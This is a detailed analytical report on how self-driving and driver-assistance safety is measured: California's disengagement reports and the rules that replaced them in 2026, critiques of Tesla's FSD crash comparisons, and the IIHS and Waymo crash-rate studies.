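Baidu reported 4.86 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018. At that rate, its 2019 mileage would have produced about 526 disengagements, but it reported six. Chance can't explain such a large drop. Baidu attributed it to the rapid expansion of its testing. Better software, easier roads and a narrower view of which disengagements to report could all have contributed, and the totals alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

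Some of the press accepted the ranking uncritically. Chiu's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?* quotes a Chinese news site that called the disengagement rate "one of the best measurements" of a company's progress, but an analyst Chiu interviewed called it "essentially worthless". TechNode wrote that the data had become an accepted way to compare companies and judge whether their cars were ready for commercial use, and that people often cited it as evidence of Waymo's lead.

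How much investors relied on disengagement rates is less clear. The Morgan Stanley letter suggests that financial analysts were watching Cruise's takeovers closely. By early 2020 some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion, but no one seems to have shown how much of that valuation depended on disengagement rates.

Baidu had just come first on disengagement rate, so it stood to benefit from comparisons between companies. But it told TechNode that such comparisons were "not that meaningful", and that the rate reflected how fast a company was improving its own technology.

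Waymo's change of position looks more convenient. Its rate fell from 0.18 to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018, and in an early 2019 blog post about those results, Waymo wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, after Baidu had overtaken it, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities or distinguish Waymo from its competitors.

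The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The 2019 post was about Waymo's own progress and did not compare it with that of other companies. In the post, Waymo also said that it relied on a wider range of data, and that disengagements in new territory were useful because they revealed problems to fix. The 2020 statement was partly about comparisons between companies, which the DMV had also warned against. Waymo added that it now did most of its driving outside California.

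Still, the 2020 statement denied that the metric gave any relevant insight into the system's capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with what Waymo had written a year earlier. The figures had also become less useful to Waymo as publicity. The halving of the disengagement rate in 2018 was too large to be chance, but the further 20% gain in miles per disengagement in 2019 could easily have been chance, since it rested on about 110 disengagements in each year. Waymo may have sincerely changed its mind, or it may have lost interest in the metric because it no longer made the company look good. Its public statements fit either explanation.

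Cruise also changed its position. Vogt had once predicted that Cruise would reach first place, and its spokesperson had promoted the November 2017 rate. In January 2020, Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal about readiness for commercial use, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had more than doubled in 2019. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid and others seemed "disingenuous".

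### What the reports were good for

The simplest argument for the reports is that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal described them in 2020 as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Arizona and Florida had become popular places to test partly because they required no such disclosure. Piekniewski (2020), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, considered the numbers flawed and easy to manipulate but plotted them every year because they were "the only glimpse of transparency" into the industry. Consumer Watchdog praised the DMV for requiring and publishing the reports.

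The filings also made it possible to catch omissions. Because Cruise had to submit an itemised list, journalists could show that it had left out the taco truck incident. If Cruise had published only a headline rate, nobody outside the company could have checked whether it counted a particular takeover.

Disengagements are also common enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock showed that deaths are too rare for a test fleet to measure, and Ward cites a study of filings up to January 2017 that found only one accident for every 178 disengagements. If some disengagements are near misses, they can reveal problems long before there are enough crashes to analyse.

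Trends in disengagement rates are most informative within one company. If its roads, drivers and reporting rules stay much the same, a falling rate is some evidence that its technology is maturing. *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020) says this is apparently why the reports are required, but argues that the reasoning is much too simple because other things are not equal. Zhao, Salako and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's data and found that the models could help predict future disengagements. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), they recommend such forecasts for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

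One objection to counting disengagements is that the count depends on the human driver. It includes unnecessary takeovers, such as when the driver is nervous or the ride is merely uncomfortable. It also misses dangers that neither the car nor the driver notices, when only luck prevents an accident. The balance between these two errors can shift over time, because a driver who supervises a better car tends to trust it more and pay less attention.

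Suppose a test fleet gets into 100 dangerous situations in a year, and its drivers take over in 90 of them. The next year, over the same distance, better software reduces the number of dangerous situations to 80, but the drivers have grown complacent and take over in only 40. The disengagement rate has fallen by more than half, even though the number of dangerous situations that nobody corrected has risen from 10 to 40.

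Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a good trend. Software that has improved on average for years can still get worse with its latest update, and a model fitted to the old trend can't detect this until the failures begin. The current version is the one that matters for safety, and it has the least data. They add that judging companies by disengagement rates encourages them to improve the rate instead of the car's safety.

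*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places more of the blame on how people used the reports. A regulator can collect data that are good for monitoring each company but unsuitable for ranking them. To conclude from the 2019 filings that Baidu's cars were safer than Waymo's, one would have to assume that fewer disengagements mean a safer car, that a mile is an equal test for both fleets, that the fleets drove in similar conditions, and that both companies recorded disengagements in the same way. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write down such assumptions before using compliance data to compare systems.

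This is a sensible rule for researchers, but the paper supports it with an argument and no test of whether it would change anyone's behaviour. California's experience suggests that it might not change press coverage. In 2020 a DMV spokesman warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies, but newspapers ranked the companies anyway, because their readers wanted a ranking and two columns of numbers were enough to make one.

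### The 2026 replacement

California abolished disengagement reports in regulations it adopted on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Mondaq reports that the department had proposed in 2025 to require the reports every month, alongside several new measures.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety. Commenters suggested replacing disengagements with one of these measures, a count of system failures. The department agreed and wrote that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance, since many happen for routine or discretionary reasons.

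In explaining its decision, the department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of automated mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions". But the legal definition covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. Cruise had relied on that narrower reading when it left out the crosswalk incident. The department abolished the reports partly because, on its broad reading, they included too much, even though companies had used the narrow reading to keep takeovers out of them. A clearer definition might have solved both problems.

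The industry helped choose its own measure, which is a good reason to examine the replacement closely but doesn't show that the choice was wrong. Zhao and colleagues, who were assessing the cars rather than selling them, had also objected that many disengagements were unrelated to danger.

The main measures are now as follows.

| Measure | What a company must report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
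| System failures | Each time a driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilizations | Each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | Each time a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
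| Distance | Miles driven in automated mode | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | Crashes in California that federal rules require companies to report | Testing and deployment |

Police officers can also issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV. According to the Assembly paper, the notices carry no set penalty.

Companies had to report system failures, immobilizations, braking and mileage from August 26, 2026, 120 days after the regulations took effect on April 28. Under the California DMV's legal text, reports of system failures and immobilizations are due around the middle of the following month, so the first should have arrived in mid-September. The section on system failures specifies what companies must send to the DMV but does not require the DMV to publish it.

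The new rules fix some of the old problems. Commercial driverless services must now report their mileage and immobilizations, which narrows the largest gap in the old data. Hard braking has a numerical threshold that a computer can apply to the car's own records, which leaves much less room for interpretation than "safe operation" did. Companies must also report system failures even if a simulation predicts no harm would have followed.

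But a company must still decide what counts as a system failure. Ward traced 1,926 of the disengagements in the 2023 reports, or 29%, to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory plan for the car's movements. A system that misjudges what a cyclist is about to do may be working as its engineers built it. The new definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", but a company could argue that an ordinary bad decision is neither. If companies read the definition that way, the number of reported events will fall sharply even if the cars don't change.

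The definition of immobilization has a similar weakness. A stopped car counts only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it. If a remote worker advises the car and it then drives off by itself, the company doesn't have to report an immobilization, however long the car blocked the road. According to the Assembly paper, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but eventually completed their trips. Many of those stops might not count as immobilizations under the new rule.

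The DMV also changed the braking rule after companies commented on it. It limited the rule to roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph and dropped a requirement to explain the cause of each event in full. It argued that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public, and hard braking is sometimes the right response to a hazard. However, companies report their total miles for each type of permit, while only the miles on these faster roads can produce a reportable braking event. Dividing reported events by total miles therefore gives a misleadingly low rate for a company that drives mostly on slow city streets.

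Companies still choose their test roads and write the reports themselves. They also have a strong reason to keep the counts low. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for commercial deployment, a permit applicant must submit its crashes and braking events from the previous year and, depending on the type of system, its system failures or immobilizations. The DMV can ask for sensor data to check individual incidents, which should make omissions riskier, but it first has to learn that an incident happened.

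## Tesla's comparisons with the average driver

Tesla's main driving product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible for the car. California's disengagement reports did not cover driver assistance and so never included FSD. The public therefore knows its safety record mainly from figures that Tesla publishes. The best-known figures compare cars using FSD with the average American driver. In 2025 Tesla executives said FSD was 10 times safer, and the company later changed the claim to seven times.

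In May 2026 Reuters published an examination of these claims. It had asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the results misleading marketing. Reuters found several faults but reported a measured effect on the headline ratio for only one.

### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla counts a "major collision" when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. To get a US average, it divided the miles driven by all vehicles in the country by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of tow-away crashes, in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Many of these crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so the average driver's total included crashes that Tesla would not have counted against its own cars.

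Tesla has good reasons to use the tow-away database. About 72% of the crashes in another federal database caused only property damage, and a third database covers only fatal crashes. But the tow-away database also records whether airbags deployed. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the average driver. Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed.

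Benedetti warned that this did not make FSD three times safer than the average driver, because his calculation corrected only one fault. The tenfold figure also combined FSD with Autopilot, an older Tesla system intended for highways, where cars cover long distances with few crashes. In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures and changed its claim to seven times safer, or "85% less crashes", but kept the tow-away baseline. If the mismatch still inflates the ratio about threefold, correcting for it would reduce the figure from seven times to a little over two.

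Tesla estimated the US average for minor collisions even less directly. It multiplied its figure for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars, so any error in the major-collision figure carries over to the average for minor collisions. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes Tesla's claim of "7x fewer minor collisions" in *New Tesla FSD safety data* and concludes that none of the headline claims stand up to scrutiny.

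### The other faults

| Feature of the comparison | Who benefits | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes compared with tow-away crashes | Tesla | About threefold |
| Cars averaging 4.1 years old compared with a fleet averaging 12.8 | Tesla | Unknown |
| More highway driving with FSD | Tesla | Unknown for the US average, but Tesla's own fleet gives an indication |
| Crashes more than 5 seconds after FSD switches off left out | Tesla | Unknown |
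| Crashes lost when a car cannot send data | Tesla | Unknown |
| Crashes that nobody reported to the police missing from the US average | The average driver | Unknown |

Newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking, so they crash less than older ones whoever is driving. Tesla's own data suggest that this effect could be large. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence prepared for European regulators, covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. Manually driven Teslas without active safety features, mostly early models, had 2.3 times as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas with them. Dividing Benedetti's threefold figure by 2.3 would still be wrong, because early Teslas and their owners may differ from the average American car and driver.

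The time window is harder to judge. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, which it says allows time for a driver to notice a hazard and take over. Federal rules require companies to report a crash if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's window could miss a crash in which FSD created a dangerous situation and the driver took over but struggled for ten seconds before impact, while the federal window could include crashes that had nothing to do with FSD.

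Senators Edward Markey and Blumenthal raised the problem of lost data in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla's safety report acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems can prevent Tesla from recording a crash. The most violent crashes are the most likely to cause such damage and are also likely to produce a police report, so the federal count can include crashes that Tesla's count misses. The letter's other criticisms of the method mostly repeat and cite the Reuters findings, so they are not independent confirmation.

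Police reports are also incomplete, which biases the comparison against Tesla. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries and 60% of those with only property damage go unreported. Its own cars record airbag deployments automatically, even if no one calls the police.

Besides the problems with the counts, Tesla is comparing people who drive with FSD to people who drive without it, rather than software to people. A car using FSD has a human driver who can prevent a crash, and each crash prevented this way improves FSD's record. Drivers also decide when to switch the system on, and research cited by Reuters shows that they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so they allow a more direct test of software against people.

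At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive." He added that Tesla would first look closely at the safety statistics. But those statistics come from drivers whom Tesla required to pay attention, so they can't show how many crashes there would be if drivers stopped paying attention.

### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

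Tesla calls the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid" one. It also gives a much smaller ratio than the comparison with the average driver. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, gives Tesla's US figures in mid-2026 as one major collision every 5.5 million miles with FSD and one every 2.2 million miles for manual driving with active safety features, a ratio of 2.5. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million and 717,000 miles, a ratio of 2.2.

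Readers can use the dashboard to check how much of this comes from the choice of roads. In its 2025 data, highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles. The table gives major collisions per million miles in North America.

| Road type | Manual, with active safety features | FSD | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 1.8 |
| Arterial roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 3.2 |
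| Urban collector roads | 0.760 | 0.383 | 2.0 |
| Local streets | 0.999 | 0.597 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 0.507 | 0.200 | 2.5 |

The ratio for all roads is higher than the ratio on three of the four road types because a larger share of FSD miles than of manual miles is on roads where crashes are less common. FSD cars had 382 major collisions in about 1.9 billion miles. Manually driven Teslas, at their own crash rates, would have had about 752 over the same number of miles on each type of road. Adjusting for road type therefore reduces the ratio from 2.5 to about 2.0.

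Tesla says that its fleet data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that readers should not treat the results "as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". The FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer, while the manual group also includes older cars.

### No major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres

On July 29, 2026, Tesla released figures from the five EU countries where FSD was then in use. IT之家 reported that cars using FSD had driven 41.9 million km on highways without a major collision, which Tesla described as 8.5 times safer than manual driving with active safety features. On other roads, they had six collisions in 23.8 million km, which Tesla described as 2.8 times safer. Tesla's overall figure was 5.2 times safer.

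A record with no collisions can't give a finite ratio, because that would mean dividing by zero. Tesla may have counted one collision instead of none. This would give a ratio of 8.5 if manually driven Teslas had one collision every 4.9 million km, which is close to the one every 4.2 million km that Tesla published in September.

The rule of three gives a more defensible answer, an upper bound on FSD's highway rate of one collision every 14 million km. Compared with the September rate for manual driving, FSD was at least 3.3 times safer on highways. The data were compatible with a ratio of 8.5, but also with 4 or 20.

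*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by late August, FSD cars had three highway collisions in 65.5 million km. On all roads, they had 12 collisions in 102.1 million km, while manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,295.7 million km. The collision rate was therefore 4.1 times as high in manually driven Teslas, down from 5.2 times in July, when there was less driving to count. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.4 to 8.0, because FSD cars had only 12 collisions. Highways again made up more of the FSD driving, and comparing the same mix of roads reduces the ratio to 3.4, with an interval of roughly 1.9 to 6.5.

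Tesla's baselines also differ, for reasons that are unexplained. The September figures imply 0.48 collisions per million km for manual driving with active safety features, while the dashboard gives 0.18 major collisions per million km for such driving across Europe in 2025. The two sets of figures may cover different countries or define collisions differently. If the September data use the same definition for FSD and manual driving, this difference does not affect the ratio of 4.1.

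The baseline matters more for July's highway record, which had no major collisions. At the dashboard's lower rate, manually driven Teslas would have had about three major collisions in 41.9 million km. A fleet with the same collision rate would still have about a 5% chance of having none over that distance.

### The case that FSD reduces crashes

The North American data are still reasonable evidence that people crash less when they use FSD. With 382 collisions, chance has little effect on the road-matched ratio of 2.0 (interval about 1.8 to 2.2). FSD had the lower collision rate on every type of road, and the comparison uses the same definition of a collision for both groups.

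The five-second window is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Tesla counts a crash that falls just outside the window as manual rather than FSD. About 350 such crashes, nearly as many as Tesla attributed to FSD, would have to be counted as FSD to bring the road-matched ratio down to 1. Recounting 100 of them this way would reduce the ratio to about 1.5.

Changes over time provide some of the best evidence for the software. On urban collector roads in 2024, cars using FSD had 0.67 major collisions per million miles, not much better than the 0.78 for manually driven cars. A year later, after a major software release, the FSD rate was 0.38 and the manual rate had barely changed. Drivers could already avoid using FSD in difficult traffic in 2024, so avoiding it there doesn't by itself explain why the gap grew. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold over that year, and the new users may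 have been safer drivers or may have used the system differently.

Tesla also reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with FSD than with manual driving, depending on the type of road. This is consistent with FSD avoiding dangerous situations, but the link between these events and crashes is not well established.

The main weakness is still that drivers switch FSD on and off. Tesla could reduce this problem by comparing the same owners' crash rates before and after they got FSD, across all their miles, including those they drove manually. If FSD only looked safer because owners did the hardest driving themselves, their total crash rate would not fall.

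On the evidence so far, FSD with an attentive driver probably prevents some crashes, and it may halve the number in which airbags deploy. The data are much weaker evidence about deaths, because airbag deployments are an imperfect guide to them. Tesla acknowledges that some fatal crashes involve no deployment.

Evidence against FSD needs the same scrutiny. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labelled video from FSD cars, and seven said they would not trust the system to drive them. They described cars that hit animals, sped and nearly struck children. These accounts help identify FSD's failures, but they can't show how common those failures are, because the workers saw only the clips Tesla assigned to them and nobody has said how many miles of driving the clips came from.

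### How Tesla used the figures

On an earnings call in July 2025, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD "being 10x safer" would increase sales, and compared the $99 monthly subscription to having a personal chauffeur. The company's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the tenfold claim at the November shareholder meeting, where investors approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Musk. Musk showed the 85% figure at the same meeting. Tesla's website still carried the sevenfold claim in May 2026, along with a warning that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

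Tesla also told European regulators, on one slide, that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla gave its statistics to Sweden and the Netherlands.

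Tesla has also claimed that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. The estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, making the Netherlands the first country in Europe to do so. According to Alvarez, RDW says its assessment covered 1.8 million km of data, more than 1,000 test runs and 24 million km of customer driving. The customer driving can't have been a basis for the original approval, because Dutch owners could not use FSD until then. RDW said customers drove those kilometres "without relevant incidents", but what that means depends on which incidents it considers relevant.

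Tesla gave European regulators evidence that included about a million miles of test driving with no collisions "due to FSD performance". At the collision rate for manual driving in Tesla's dashboard, ordinary European owners would have had only about 0.3 major collisions in that distance, so a clean record is very weak evidence of safety. Seven researchers reviewed Tesla's evidence for a Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They also considered the sample too small, and they objected that Tesla had compared its own trained drivers with ordinary owners. All seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

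Tesla says that RDW worked with it for several months to check the North American crash data. This check could confirm that Tesla had counted its collisions correctly, but not that FSD caused the difference in rates. RDW told Reuters that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently", but did not comment on Tesla's European data. It has also said that correct use of FSD makes "a positive contribution to road safety". The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports this claim, and that independent research has found no benefit from such systems beyond the safety features EU law already requires.

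Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions for either the May or the October investigation. Its main public defence is on its safety page, where it concedes that its US average has limitations but calls the improvement in safety "clear and undeniable". In September it also published the dashboard, which Reuters reports it described as "one of the key pieces of evidence" behind the Dutch approval. Outsiders can now check Tesla's totals by road type, but not the individual crash records.

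Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on December 1, EU member states may vote on approving it as early as December 15.

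## Crash counts, missing mileage and the Waymo evidence

Tesla chooses which of its records to publish, but the US government also requires companies to report certain crashes of automated and driver-assistance systems. Under the Standing General Order of 2021, these reports go to NHTSA, which publishes them every month. Using the reports to make a fair comparison with human drivers is much harder than counting them, and so far researchers have managed it mainly for Waymo.

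### What the Standing General Order collects

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) explains the current reporting rules. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, a crash also counts if a vehicle was towed away. These reports are due within five days.

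Each month, companies report the less serious crashes of their self-driving cars. Until June 2025, they had to include crashes that caused any damage. Now they must report a minor crash only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if their car was the only vehicle involved, or if their car struck something. NHTSA wanted to filter out minor crashes in which another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi. These are common, so a company's count could have fallen in mid-2025 even if its cars drove no better.

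In 2026 NHTSA declined to make companies report mileage along with crashes, because it considers its reporting order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask a company for mileage during an investigation. Leaving mileage out of routine reports makes sense for finding defects, since a robotaxi that drives past stopped school buses may have a defect regardless of how far the fleet has driven. But without mileage, the public can't calculate a crash rate.

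### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Raw crash counts make driverless cars look worse than they are. Two companies may report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. Robotaxi companies also report incidents that no ordinary driver would, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurers' research body IIHS, tried to correct for these differences.

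1. NHTSA's database contained 1,692 records of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents.
2. The researchers excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes. They dropped two more that lacked a usable description, which left 736.
3. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, which together make up 22% of the 736.
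4. Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage. They counted 41 similar crashes for Cruise, but whether that is a good or bad record depends on how far its cars drove.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

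The database also includes the count of driverless Waymo crashes from before the researchers judged their severity, so readers can see how much that judgement matters.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after step 2 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
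| Definitely police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Waymo's 372 crashes include nearly every bump, while the human figure includes only crashes that reached a police database. A critic who compared the two could accurately say that Waymo reported more crashes per mile than human drivers did, but the comparison would be uneven.

### How far to trust the result

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the severity judgements are subjective. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They also counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly dismissed 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they judged too minor, which seems unlikely.

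The researchers also checked their judgements against signs in the companies' reports that police were involved. These signs appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. The researchers inferred that they had probably overestimated how many crashes reached the police. However, the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 would have involved the police, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower. This is only a rough alternative, because police can attend a crash without filing a report.

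Waymo supplied the mileage and crash descriptions for its own vehicles, and nearly all the descriptions in the database contained redactions. IIHS funded the study, but two of the authors had earlier worked with Waymo employees to write a checklist for such studies.

The roads were not perfectly matched either. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. No one has published mileage by speed limit for both groups, so it's unclear how much this affects the comparison. The human figures for San Francisco also cover a wider area that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was only 35%, and because that estimate is based on 25 crashes, the true figure could plausibly be from about 4% to 58%.

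Another problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the car. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. That would be 0.58 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 1.49.

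Some results for specific types of crash are based on very few events. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the study can't show whether cyclists are safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers. The evidence on rear-end crashes is stronger. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and the low end of the interval is still a 63% reduction.

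### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub. The comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas, up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
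| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human benchmarks come from police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for underreporting, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

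These choices make the human benchmark for injuries about 2.5 times as high as the one in the IIHS study. Waymo also counts more of its own injury crashes than IIHS did, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.28, because it includes any alleged injury. The two differences nearly cancel out, so Waymo's reduction of 82% is close to the 81% that IIHS found. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would fall to about 74%.

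The airbag comparison avoids Tesla's mistake because it counts airbag deployments for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's headline figure is an 82% reduction, relative to the human benchmark, in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Waymo could have chosen the more flattering 95% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car.

Another objection is that robotaxis are newer than the average car. Swiss Re, an insurance company, worked with Waymo on a study of claims covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

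When it launched the data hub, Waymo (2024) reported headline reductions of 84% in airbag crashes, 73% in injury crashes and 48% in police-reported crashes. In June 2025 it removed the police-reported figure, the smallest of the three, from the web page and added one for serious injuries, which is now the largest headline reduction.

Waymo (2025) gave two reasons in its release notes for dropping the comparison of police-reported crashes: severe crashes matter more for safety, and California's police data omit many crashes that only damage property. The IIHS figures support the second reason. Human drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix had similar rates of injury crashes, at 1.27 and 1.33 per million miles, but their rates for all police-reported crashes were 2.40 and 4.63. Arizona's lower damage threshold may explain some of that gap. Leaving out human crashes would make Waymo look worse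 than it is, so it had a fair reason to drop the comparison. It also kept the police-reported results in a file that anyone could download.

In September 2025 Waymo announced that it would stop comparing its cars with human drivers on crashes involving any property damage. Its reason, which also seems sound, was that no human crash data follow the federal order's new reporting rules.

### "Ten times" and "20 times"

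The claim that Waymo is ten times safer has referred to different levels of injury and different sets of cities. Electrek (2023) reported that Waymo's cars were "up to 10 times" less likely to cause injury, but that figure came from San Francisco alone. In January 2026 Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, claimed "more than a ten-fold reduction" in crashes with serious injuries or deaths across all of Waymo's cities.

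By September 2026, Waymo was claiming "20x fewer" of these serious crashes. Its reported reduction had risen from 92% in March to 94% in June and 95% in September. That three-percentage-point increase raised the ratio behind the "20x" claim from about 12 to nearly 20.

The data hub reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, which implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo, a ratio of about 19. With only three Waymo crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to more than 90. One more Waymo crash would have reduced the observed ratio to about 14.

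Waymo may also have missed some serious crashes. It requests a police report only if its own federal report described the injury as serious or fatal. If Waymo recorded an injury as moderate but the police recorded it as serious, the crash would not count against Waymo, although a similar human crash would count in the benchmark. Three missed crashes would still leave Waymo with about a tenth of the human rate, so there is good evidence for a large reduction but not for a factor of 20.

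Waymo made its strongest claim in the same September post, where it called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. According to a footnote, this is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented, assuming at least one person injured in each. But the estimate depends on the benchmark, and would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo has reason to make some correction, but 841 is still an estimate rather than a minimum.

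### Deaths

It is still unknown whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 calculation required 275 million miles without a death, which would have taken their example fleet more than a decade to drive. Waymo now drives that far in about 16 months, and its total mileage had almost reached 275 million by June 2026.

However, Waymo had not done so without a death. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that its cars had been in two fatal crashes by January 2026, although they were not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the same calculation requires about 580 million miles. At roughly 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that around the end of 2027 if its cars had no more fatal crashes. Phil Koopman, who also criticised Tesla's figures, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

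Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that a simple calculation puts Waymo's death rate above the national average. Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is one per 64 million, compared with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. But with only two crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a seventh of the national rate to more than four times as high.

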